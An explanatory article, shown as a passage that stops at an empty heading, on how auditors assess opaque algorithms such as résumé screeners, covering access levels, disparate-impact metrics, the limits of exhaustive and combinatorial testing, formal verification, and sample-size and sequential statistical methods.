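# Auditing opaque algorithms when their outputs cannot all be tested

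## What it means to audit an opaque algorithm

In an algorithm audit, an auditor systematically checks an automated system against a stated standard and reports the result to someone who can act on it. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, predicts whether defendants will reoffend, or chooses what people see on social media. Many such systems are opaque, meaning that people outside the company that built them, and sometimes people inside it, cannot inspect how the systems reach a decision. The auditor then has to judge the system largely by its outputs.

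An employer might buy a résumé screener from a software vendor to decide which applicants to recommend for interview. Suppose it recommends 50% of the applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B, where the groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. A regulator would ask whether the screener puts group B at an unlawful disadvantage. In the United States, under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) regulations (2024 edition), a hiring procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group generally counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance. The difference between 50% and 40% helps the regulator assess adverse impact, but not whether the screener has been validated.

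### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where the vendor hides its code and data from competitors and from applicants who might tailor their résumés to the algorithm. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code even when a company hands it over. The third is the complexity of learned models. A machine-learning system sets its internal numbers by fitting them to examples, and the result need not correspond to any reasoning a person could follow. Burrell's examples include a spam filter that gives each word a numerical weight. Anyone can read the weights, but a verdict based on the sum of a great many of them is still hard to explain.

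Secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity call for different remedies. A court can order disclosure, and a regulator that lacks engineers can hire some. Neither remedy removes complexity, because full disclosure of a large model yields a very long list of numbers. For an auditor with competent staff, then, an opaque algorithm is one whose reasoning outsiders cannot inspect because it is secret, too complex to interpret, or both.

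An opaque system can still be audited. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability, a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against set standards, from explainability, which concerns making its workings understandable to people. Auditability depends on such things as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. If the employer keeps a record of every application and every recommendation, an auditor can work out how the screener treats group B without understanding how it computes its recommendations.

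### Accountability, and the audit's part in it

Knowing how the screener treats group B does little for a rejected applicant unless someone is accountable for it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European Union governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the screener, the employer and the vendor are both actors. The forum might be a regulator, a court or, under Bovens's definition, a journalist.

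Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He deliberately uses "consequences" as a broader term than "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anyone but can be very effective at getting redress, and bad publicity can hurt an actor as much as a fine.

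Transparency alone does not meet this test. The vendor could publish its recommendation rates every month, but if no particular body had the job of scrutinising them, nothing would have to happen as a result. An audit goes further because somebody has checked the figures against a standard, but it does not amount to accountability either. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Enforcement takes a parliament with power over the minister responsible. An algorithm auditor is mostly in the same position. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information that forums must then work to understand, use and apply.

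*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a 2026 study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, adopts a broader definition of an audit as an independent assessment with accountability as its objective. It places the evaluation within a wider process in which the audited organisation faces consequences or otherwise has to act on the findings. That is a reasonable ambition, but separating the evaluation from its consequences makes it possible to describe an audit as competent even if everybody ignored it. An audit can also satisfy the wording of a standard but miss its purpose, and give a poor system credibility it has not earned, which researchers call audit washing. The study cites work on New York City's mandatory hiring audits as an example of how an incomplete assessment might still comply.

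### What the auditor sees

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's code, its internal computations and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes a range of grey-box access between the two. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

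For the screener, a black-box auditor uploads a résumé and sees "recommend" or "do not recommend". A grey-box auditor might also see the score behind the answer, and so learn that an applicant narrowly missed the cut-off. A white-box auditor can inspect the model's internals and trace which words in the résumé affected the score. Only someone with outside-the-box access would find out that the vendor had trained the model on, say, ten years of one company's hiring decisions.

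Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. It yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, and it works for any kind of model. This kind of testing also suits software better than people. A screening algorithm can judge 500 versions of the same application, each with one line changed, but nobody could expect a human recruiter's answers to the same task to reflect an ordinary day's work. Cen and Alur say the results of such tests are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system that it runs on real applicants. How to prove that it has done so, and whether black-box access is enough, are still disputed.

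The audit set is the collection of inputs on which the auditor observes the system. It can consist of queries that the auditor wrote, or of real applications whose outcomes the employer logged, in which case the auditor may send no queries. Either way, the evidence is a list of inputs with their outputs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites a taxonomy of five audit methods. One involves reading code, and the other four, which include scraping, fake accounts and data from volunteers, involve inferring behaviour from outputs. The vast majority of published studies of social media and other platforms use those four. According to the same paper, these methods give only a limited understanding of the mechanism that produces the effects.

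### Measuring bias in the outputs

Suppose the audit set holds 1,000 applications from each group, and the screener recommends 500 people from group A and 400 from group B. (An audit set is only a sample, so its rates may differ from the rates over all applicants; for the moment, treat them as equal.)

A group's selection rate is the share of it that receives the favourable outcome, here 50% for group A and 40% for group B. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates:

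50% − 40% = 10 percentage points.

The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

40% ÷ 50% = 0.8.

Two screeners can have the same gap but very different impact ratios. A screener that recommended 12% of group A and 2% of group B would also have a 10-point gap, but its impact ratio would be about 0.17, and a member of group A would be six times as likely to get an interview. At 95% and 85%, the gap is again 10 points, but the ratio is 0.89. When few people get a favourable outcome, the ratio is usually more informative than the gap.

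Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above four-fifths. The screener's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it falls in neither category. Rejecting one more applicant from group B would have lowered the ratio to 0.798, below the threshold.

A verdict should not depend on one applicant, and the regulations do not require it to. The rule is a prompt for further inquiry. A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not be, if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants atypical.

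The result also depends on whether the auditor applies the rule to the whole selection process or to a single component. Under the regulations, federal agencies look first at the whole process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will not usually pursue a single component. Suppose the employer then hires 50 of the 500 recommended applicants from group A and 50 of the 400 from group B. That is 5% of all applicants from each group, so the ratio for the whole process is 1. The screener's ratio of 0.8 would usually draw no federal action, even though 100 fewer people from group B got an interview.

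The rule may soon lose its official standing. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC intended to rescind the guidelines that contain it, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove a federal benchmark, but New York City's audit law for hiring software would still rely on the ratio.

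The arithmetic so far does not depend on whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, takes this into account by requiring equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group. It can conflict with demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates overall, because one group may have a larger share of qualified applicants. A screener that treats qualified people alike will then tend to recommend a larger share of that group. A screener can also recommend equal shares of both groups but choose carelessly within group B, and so pass over its qualified members.

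The running example is compatible with either verdict:

| Assumed applicant pool (1,000 per group) | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Selection rate among the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 qualified in A, 600 in B | 480 qualified, 20 unqualified | 360 qualified, 40 unqualified | 60% in A, 60% in B |
| 600 qualified in A, 600 in B | 480 qualified, 20 unqualified | 360 qualified, 40 unqualified | 80% in A, 60% in B |

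The screener recommends the same people in both rows, and the impact ratio is 0.8 in both. But equal opportunity holds in the first row and fails badly in the second. An auditor who has only the recommendations cannot tell which row is true.

*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives the main technical argument against requiring demographic parity, which is that even a screener that never made a mistake would violate it if the groups differed in their share of qualified people. This argument assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. In practice, "qualified" often means that an earlier manager hired the person or rated them well, and *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) points out that a group's lower rate of positive labels may reflect the bias of whoever assigned them. Suppose that in the first row managers had overlooked 200 good applicants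 from group B. The group would then have 800 qualified people, and since the screener recommended only 400 people from it, the selection rate among the qualified would be at most 50%, against 60% in group A. A screener that passes the equal opportunity test on the managers' labels would then repeat the managers' bias. Demographic parity can be measured without these labels, which is one reason audits report it so often.

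### Who audits, and when

A developer can audit its own product, a company can hire an auditor, or an outsider can investigate uninvited. The literature calls these first-, second- and third-party audits, but not consistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer, so a consulting firm paid by the developer is a second party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) describes third-party audits as those carried out by ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically for the purpose, and observes that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits do not conventionally count as audits. The terms "developer", "hired auditor" and "outsider" avoid this ambiguity.

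The labels reflect a disagreement about what an audit requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which deals with compliance audits, requires formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that others know how to act. In Scheffler (2026), *Opening AI's black box*, Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the book *Auditing AI* (2026), instead describes an audit as a way of finding out how a system works "without direct access to the internals". A journalist who sends the screener 2,000 invented résumés, compares the results with the four-fifths rule and publishes them for regulators to read has carried out an audit by Metaxa's definition but not by the framework's. The broader definition seems preferable, provided that there is a stated standard and somebody can act on the report.

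Developers can see more of an algorithm than anyone else. SMACTR, a published framework for internal audits, assumes cooperative access to design documents and engineers, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* notes. But Verma and colleagues report that outside stakeholders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Diakopoulos would rather call it an evaluation when a product team checks its own work. By that standard, much of what is called auditing is mislabelled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems as well as their components, found that most had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

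Timing affects what an auditor can find. Before deployment, the vendor or a hired auditor can run the screener on old or invented applications and fix a problem before anyone loses an interview because of it. Diakopoulos considers such audits particularly necessary for certain high-risk or rare situations. Outsiders can seldom do this, because they need the developer's invitation or a legal right of access. After deployment, an auditor can examine real applicants and outcomes, either once, at intervals or continuously. By then the screener has already turned people away, and Verma and colleagues warn that harm can keep spreading while the remedy is delayed.

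## Why every output cannot be tested

The most thorough way to audit the screener before deployment would be to submit every possible application and check every answer. A tester can check every case if the system is small enough. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a program that must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser and other components.

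### Counting the inputs

Suppose applicants fill in an online form with 20 fields, and each field is a menu of 10 options. One field allows 10 different answers, two fields allow 10 × 10 = 100, and all 20 allow 10^20. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take

10^20 ÷ 10^6 = 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years.

Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an earlier article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a control system with 20 sensors, each with 10 possible values. They estimate that testing every combination would take billions of years, which implies a slower rate of at most about 3,000 tests a second.

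More hardware would help with the form. A billion computers, each running a million tests a second, would finish in about 28 hours. No employer would pay for that, but it is at least conceivable. With free text it is not. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts 100 tokens long is

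100,000^100 = 10^500.

The same billion computers would need 10^485 seconds to test every prompt, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 made sense, 10^100 would remain, which is still too many to test. Most résumés are also longer than 100 tokens, which makes the number of possible prompts even larger.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A system with 72 possible inputs is an exception if it always gives the same answer to the same input, because every input can be tested. Dijkstra's remark holds for the form and the chatbot, where a passed test covers only one input out of 10^20 or 10^500 respectively.

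### Obstacles that faster computers would not remove

These counts are based on one output per input. But a chatbot usually picks each token of its reply at random from a weighted list, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply once can get a harmful one the next time. To learn how often a prompt leads to a harmful reply, the auditor has to send it many times, and rarer failures take more repetitions.

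A chatbot's input is the whole conversation so far. Ten user messages of 100 tokens each can form 10^5,000 sequences, even without counting the chatbot's replies. Auditors face a similar problem with a screener that ranks applicants against each other. It might recommend a form when the other applicants are weak and reject the same form when they are strong, so the auditor would have to test every form in every possible pool of applicants.

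Vendors also update their models, sometimes every few weeks. After each update, the billion computers would have to start their 28 hours again.

Even with a complete list of outputs, an auditor would still need to know which ones were wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining the correct output for a given input. Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2008 article that generating 1,000 test inputs is of little help if nobody can work out what the system should have produced for each.

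Testers have partial solutions. The easiest is to look only for crashes, which are failures whatever the right answer was. Programmers can also write assertions into the code, which are conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. In tests of smart-card software, this method found 80 to 90% of the errors. The most demanding is to write a mathematical model of what the system should do and compute the expected outputs from it.

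Nobody has such a model for hiring. The only reliable way to test whether an applicant would do the job well is to hire them, so the employer's records show only how the people it hired have performed. If the screener rejects someone who would have done well, the employer will probably never find out. Even experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's medical or legal advice was acceptable.

### Why bias seldom shows in a single output

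Unlike a crash, bias usually can't be detected from a single output. In the running example, the screener rejects 500 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of the 1,000 from group B. Any one of those rejections might be reasonable, and the disparity appears only when somebody compares the two groups' rejection rates. A single output can sometimes reveal bias, as when a chatbot tells a user that women make poor engineers.

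Even a complete list of outputs would not settle whether the screener is biased. Suppose the form asks about a professional certificate, and the screener recommends everybody who has it and nobody else. An auditor who tried all 10^20 forms would discover this rule. But the list would contain each possible form once, whereas real applicants send in some forms often and most forms never. The impact ratio is 0.8 if 50% of group A and 40% of group B hold the certificate, but 1 if half of each group holds it, even though the screener's output for each form is the same in both cases. To measure this kind of bias, an auditor needs to know who applies, which the list does not show.

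### Testing combinations of fields

When testers cannot try every input, they can use combinatorial testing to choose a small set of inputs that includes every combination of values for any two fields, or any three or more. The method relies on the observation that most software faults do not depend on all 20 fields. For example, a program might fail only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, whatever the other readings are. Any test with that pair of values will expose the fault.

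The reduction is large because each test covers many pairs of values at once. Twenty fields make 190 pairs of fields, and each of those has 100 possible pairs of values, so there are 19,000 pairs of values to cover. One completed form covers 190 of them, so at least 100 forms are needed. Kuhn and colleagues say that 180 well-chosen forms are enough.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values across any t fields grows roughly in proportion to v^t log n, where n is the number of fields and v is the number of values per field. It therefore rises much faster with t than with n. With 20 fields of 5 values each, covering every triple takes 444 tests, and covering every set of four takes 3,019. Extending the four-way coverage to 30 fields raises the total only to 3,749.

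Studies of past software failures support stopping at a small t. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. In the other software that NIST examined (medical devices, a web browser and a web server), no failure required a combination of more than six values. But testing only pairs can be inadequate. In one experiment, researchers planted realistic faults in 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tests of all pairs found 53% of the faults, and finding them all required testing combinations of five values. Kuhn and colleagues therefore warn in the NIST guide that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40% of bugs, or more, and is not sufficient for critical software.

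These figures probably do not apply to a machine-learning screener. They describe conventional programs, in which a fault is often in a branch of code that runs only when a few conditions are met. A learned model may add up small contributions from all 20 fields and reject everyone whose total score is below a cut-off, so that a wrongful rejection depends on every field. Free text is even harder to test because it has no fields to combine until the tester defines some.

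A more basic problem for bias audits is that combinatorial testing cannot measure how often harm occurs. The tester picks the 180 forms for coverage, not for their resemblance to real applications. Each option in a menu appears in 18 of the 180 forms on average, even if only one applicant in 10,000 would choose it. If the screener mishandled 9 of the 180 forms, the auditor would have 9 failures to investigate but could not conclude that it mishandles 5% of applicants. The method is good for finding faults before deployment, but it cannot replace a sample of real applications.

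### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses no test cases. The verifier states a property mathematically and proves that the system has it for every input. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the difference is logical, since a proof covers all inputs while a test shows that at least one input gives the observed result.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to verify small neural networks. Each node in these networks computes a weighted sum and then applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the verifier knew which nodes output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each node can output either zero or a positive number, so a network with 300 nodes has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

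The Reluplex algorithm looks for a counterexample, an input that would violate the property being checked. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules, corrects those values step by step, and splits a node into its two cases only when it has to. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks of 300 nodes each, built as a prototype for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

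They also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their own results show that verification can still succeed on particular networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the technique to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But language models have billions of parameters, and the method requires access to all of them, so an auditor with black-box access could not use it.

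Proofs about conventional software advanced much faster in 2026, because AI systems began to write them. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Such work had historically taken years of expert effort. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries and show that each will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, far more than the 10^500 prompts. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete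 program on x86 chips, which are much more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project.

Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and nobody will read them. As Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, people don't need to, because a small, verified program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof.

People do have to read the specification, which states what the proof is meant to establish. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. In their example, an AI system had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise can never be true, and the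 false claim becomes provable. Similarly, a vendor could prove that its screener recommends every qualified applicant by defining "qualified" so narrowly that nobody meets the definition.

### Why memory safety is easier to specify than fairness

Memory safety means, roughly, that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Engineers broadly agree on what counts as a violation, which happens within a single run and doesn't depend on who the user is. Keles observes that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users, and a decision about who gets an interview is very close to them. A proof that the screener's software is memory-safe would be useful, but the software could run without errors and still reject applicants unfairly.

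Some fairness properties can also be proved this way. A verifier might prove that changing the answer in the gender field, with everything else fixed, never changes the recommendation. This is feasible for a small model, and it would rule out one kind of discrimination across all 10^20 forms. But the screener that uses only the certificate passes this test, and its impact ratio can still be 0.8.

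To prove something about the impact ratio itself, the verifier has to include an assumption about the applicants in the specification, such as that half of each group holds the certificate. For equal opportunity, the specification must also define who is qualified, which brings back the oracle problem. The proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but somebody has to collect data to find out whether they are true of the people who apply next month.

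## How a small random sample can reveal bias

An auditor who cannot try all 10^20 forms can still measure how the screener treats actual applicants. A selection rate is an average over those applicants, and a modest random sample gives a good estimate of an average, however many applicants there are. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they survey a thousand people to estimate how a country will vote.

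### Why the size of the pool hardly matters

Suppose the screener recommends half of all applicants from group A. If the auditor picks an applicant from that group at random, there is a 50% chance that the screener recommended that person, whether the group has 10,000 members or 10 million. A thousand such picks behave like a thousand tosses of a fair coin, so the number of recommendations will usually be near 500. How near depends on the number of picks.

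The standard error measures how much the rate in a random sample typically differs from the true rate. For a true rate p and a sample of n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.6 percentage points when the rate is 50% and the sample is 1,000 people. About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, a margin of 3.1 points in this example. The size of the pool matters only when the auditor samples a large part of it. With a sample of 1,000, the margin is 3.1 points for a pool of 10 million people and 2.9 points for a pool of 10,000.

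Hoeffding's bound, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives a guarantee that holds for any true rate and any sample size. If p̂ is the rate in the sample, the chance of an error of ε or more satisfies

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The auditor chooses the largest acceptable error, ε, and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

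n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738 cases. This number does not depend on the size of the pool.

Increasing precision takes many more cases than increasing confidence. Halving the error to 2.5 points at 95% confidence takes 2,952 cases, and reducing it to 1 point takes 18,445. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the error at 5 points takes only 1,060. Hoeffding's bound is also conservative. The approximation with 1.96 standard errors gives 385 cases for a 5-point error, about half of Hoeffding's figure, and is accurate enough for most audits of this kind.

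### How many applicants the running example needs

The gap between two groups is harder to measure than either group's rate, because both samples contribute error. By the same kind of bound, the auditor needs 1,476 applicants from each group to estimate the gap to within 5 points, but fewer to find out whether a gap exists.

The chance that a test detects a disparity of a given size, if it exists, is the test's power. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample that achieves a chosen power. If the auditor draws equally from both groups, the number needed from each is

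n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (gap − tolerance)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to a power of 80%. The tolerance is the largest gap that the auditor is prepared to accept. With selection rates of 50% and 40% and no tolerance,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385.

A common variant of the formula gives 388, so an auditor would plan for about 390 people per group. With only 100 per group, the chance of detecting the 10-point gap falls to about 30%. If the regulator allowed gaps of up to 5 points and the auditor had to show that this gap was larger, the auditor would need about 1,540 people per group.

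The audit set in the running example has 1,000 applicants from each group, which is plenty for detecting the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

10 ± 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.24/1,000) × 100 = 10 ± 4.3 points,

or from 5.7 to 14.3 points. The method behind such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If the screener really selected both groups at the same rate, a gap of 10 points or more would turn up in fewer than 1 in 100,000 samples of this size. The auditor can therefore be confident that the disparity is not an accident of the draw.

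The sample shows a disparity, but it does not show whether the screener's impact ratio is above or below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The ratio in the sample is 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.73 to 0.88. (Intervals for ratios are usually calculated on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is 0.05 here, so the limits are 0.8 divided and multiplied by e^0.098, or about 1.10.)

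A larger sample would help only if the true ratio is some distance from 0.8. If it is 0.75, the auditor needs about 5,000 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it is below the threshold. If it is exactly 0.8, no sample will be large enough to show whether the screener meets the threshold. The uncertainty would disappear if the 2,000 people were everyone who applied that year and the auditor wanted to know only about that year. But the auditor would still need the interval to make a claim about how the screener treats applicants in general.

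Sampling each group separately greatly reduces the testing needed when one group is small. If 10% of applicants belong to group B, a simple random sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them, and the margin of error on the gap will be about 10 points. Drawing 500 from each group instead reduces the margin to about 6 points. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the size of such an audit by the minimum number of samples from each group, since extra samples from one group cannot make up for too few from the other.

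### What the auditor has to know about the sample

This assumes the auditor draws cases at random. If the vendor chooses which applications to hand over, it can pick ones that make the screener look fair, and a larger selection will only make the wrong answer look more precise. The auditor also needs the vendor to leave the screener unchanged, because the sample describes only the version that made those decisions.

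Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population before calculating anything. This is usually the people subject to the system's decisions. For the earlier screener that recommends everyone with a certain certificate, a random sample of another employer's applicants would give a precise impact ratio for that employer, but the ratio might be badly wrong for this one. If auditors cannot sample from the target population, Singh and colleagues advise them to state their conclusions about the population they did sample.

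Missing data on group membership can be just as troublesome, because applicants often decline to give their race or sex. Suppose the screener recommends 40% of group B, and 80% of the group B applicants it recommends state their group, but only 60% of those it rejects do. Among the members of group B that the auditor can identify, the selection rate will be 47%. If group A's 50% is accurate, the impact ratio will appear to be 0.94 instead of 0.8. Collecting more applications with the same disclosure rates would not correct this.

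Testing for equal opportunity takes a larger sample, because only qualified applicants count. In an example by Singh and colleagues, which used an income-prediction model built on US census data, testing for a gap in selection rates among people with high incomes took about 1.6 times as many cases as testing for a gap in overall rates.

Records also rarely show whether rejected applicants were qualified, and finding out is expensive. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies a bank that learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. To fill in the missing data, the auditor has to make the bank lend to some people it would have rejected, and the bank loses money whenever one of them defaults. The simplest approach is to do this for every rejected applicant until the auditor has enough data on all groups. The paper's methods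 avoid paying for cases from groups that don't need more data, and they cost around 50% less than the obvious alternatives on datasets about income and law students. The equivalent for the screener would be to interview or hire a random selection of the people it rejected. Few employers would volunteer for that, though it would also help solve the oracle problem.

### Who has to prove what

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a null hypothesis, a claim they keep unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof.

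A regulator could presume that the screener complies with a 5-point limit on the gap unless the auditor proves otherwise, or that it exceeds the limit unless the employer proves otherwise. With small samples, this choice can determine the verdict. Suppose the auditor has only 100 applicants per group, and the screener recommended 50 from group A and 40 from group B. The interval for the gap runs from −4 to 24 points, which includes values on both sides of the limit, so the sample cannot overturn either presumption. The employer therefore passes if the regulator presumes compliance and fails if the regulator presumes a violation. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same recommendation rates, the whole interval is above 5 points, and the employer fails under either presumption.

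The regulator's presumption also affects how much data the auditor is likely to get. If the regulator presumes compliance, an employer that fears the result does best to hand over as little as possible. Presuming a violation instead gives the employer a reason to supply enough data to clear itself. Cen and Alur criticise New York City's audit law for hiring software because it calls for statistically significant audits without specifying the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, only a finding against the tool can be statistically significant, so an employer with a fair tool could supply data indefinitely without meeting the requirement.

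### "No bias found" and "bias below a limit"

An audit that finds no statistically significant bias has not shown that the algorithm is free of substantial bias, though people often read it that way. The audit of 100 applicants per group found no statistically significant gap, but its results are compatible with a gap of more than 20 points. An auditor who wanted to avoid finding bias could make a significant result less likely by taking a small sample.

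To show that bias is below a limit, the auditor needs the upper end of the interval to fall below that limit. Suppose the screener's true recommendation rate is 50% for both groups. To have an 80% chance of showing that any gap in favour of group A is below 5 points, the auditor needs about 1,570 people from each group. For a limit of 1 point, the auditor needs about 39,000 from each. No sample can show that the gap is exactly zero, so an auditor who calls a system "free of bias" always needs to give the limit that was tested.

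Singh and colleagues note that developers who audit their own systems may prefer to presume unfairness, because rejecting that presumption lets them conclude that the model is fair. There is a good case for asking vendors to start from the same presumption, since they control the data and profit from the product. But a small employer with 200 applicants a year could not show from its own records that the gap between two groups was less than 5 points, even if its screener treated them identically. It would have to pool its data with other employers' or rely on the vendor's tests, and those applicants might differ from its own.

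Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, prefer that auditors report the range of plausible values rather than a pass or a fail, because a verdict depends heavily on where the threshold is. A regulator could still use the range to reach a verdict, for instance by finding a violation only if the whole range is above the legal limit. Reporting the range seems better because readers can then apply their own limit or presumption.

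### Why an auditor cannot simply keep checking

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of applicants in advance and tests the result once. Testing after every hundred applicants and stopping as soon as the result is significant can save money on queries, but it makes the auditor more likely to find bias in a fair screener. With a single test at the 5% level, this happens 5% of the time. If the auditor tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. The risk rises because the measured gap fluctuates as applications come in, and each extra test is another opportunity for a random fluctuation to appear significant.

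Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false accusation becomes certain if there is no limit on how many times an auditor checks the results. Ordinary confidence intervals also lose their guarantee, according to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026).

Sequential tests let an auditor check the results repeatedly as data come in. One kind treats the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, draws applicants in pairs, one from each group, and stakes a fifth of the current total on each pair. The total grows by 20% if the screener recommended only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 20% if it recommended only the applicant from group B, and stays the same if it treated both alike.

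When the screener selects both groups at the same rate, the two unequal outcomes are equally likely, so the auditor cannot expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the total ever reaching $20 to at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and stop at $20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false accusation.

At selection rates of 50% and 40%, the screener recommends only the group A applicant in 30% of pairs and only the group B applicant in 20%. The total reaches $20 after about 300 pairs on average. A fixed test that also looked only for a disadvantage to group B would need about the same amount of data, 300 people per group, for 80% power. Betting needs less data than the fixed test when the bias is worse than expected. If the rates were 50% and 30%, the same bets would reach $20 after about 100 pairs, while an auditor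 with a fixed plan would still collect all 300.

Statisticians call a running total of this kind an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the factors from successive bets can be multiplied without invalidating the test. Multiplying p-values, the usual measure of significance, comes with no such guarantee.

The auditor can even choose each new case based on earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues did this to look for weak spots in a system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to focus on the categories with low accuracy. In some of their experiments, such tests reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. But as with combinatorial testing, the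 auditor can't use cases chosen this way to estimate a selection rate.

### How much sequential tests save

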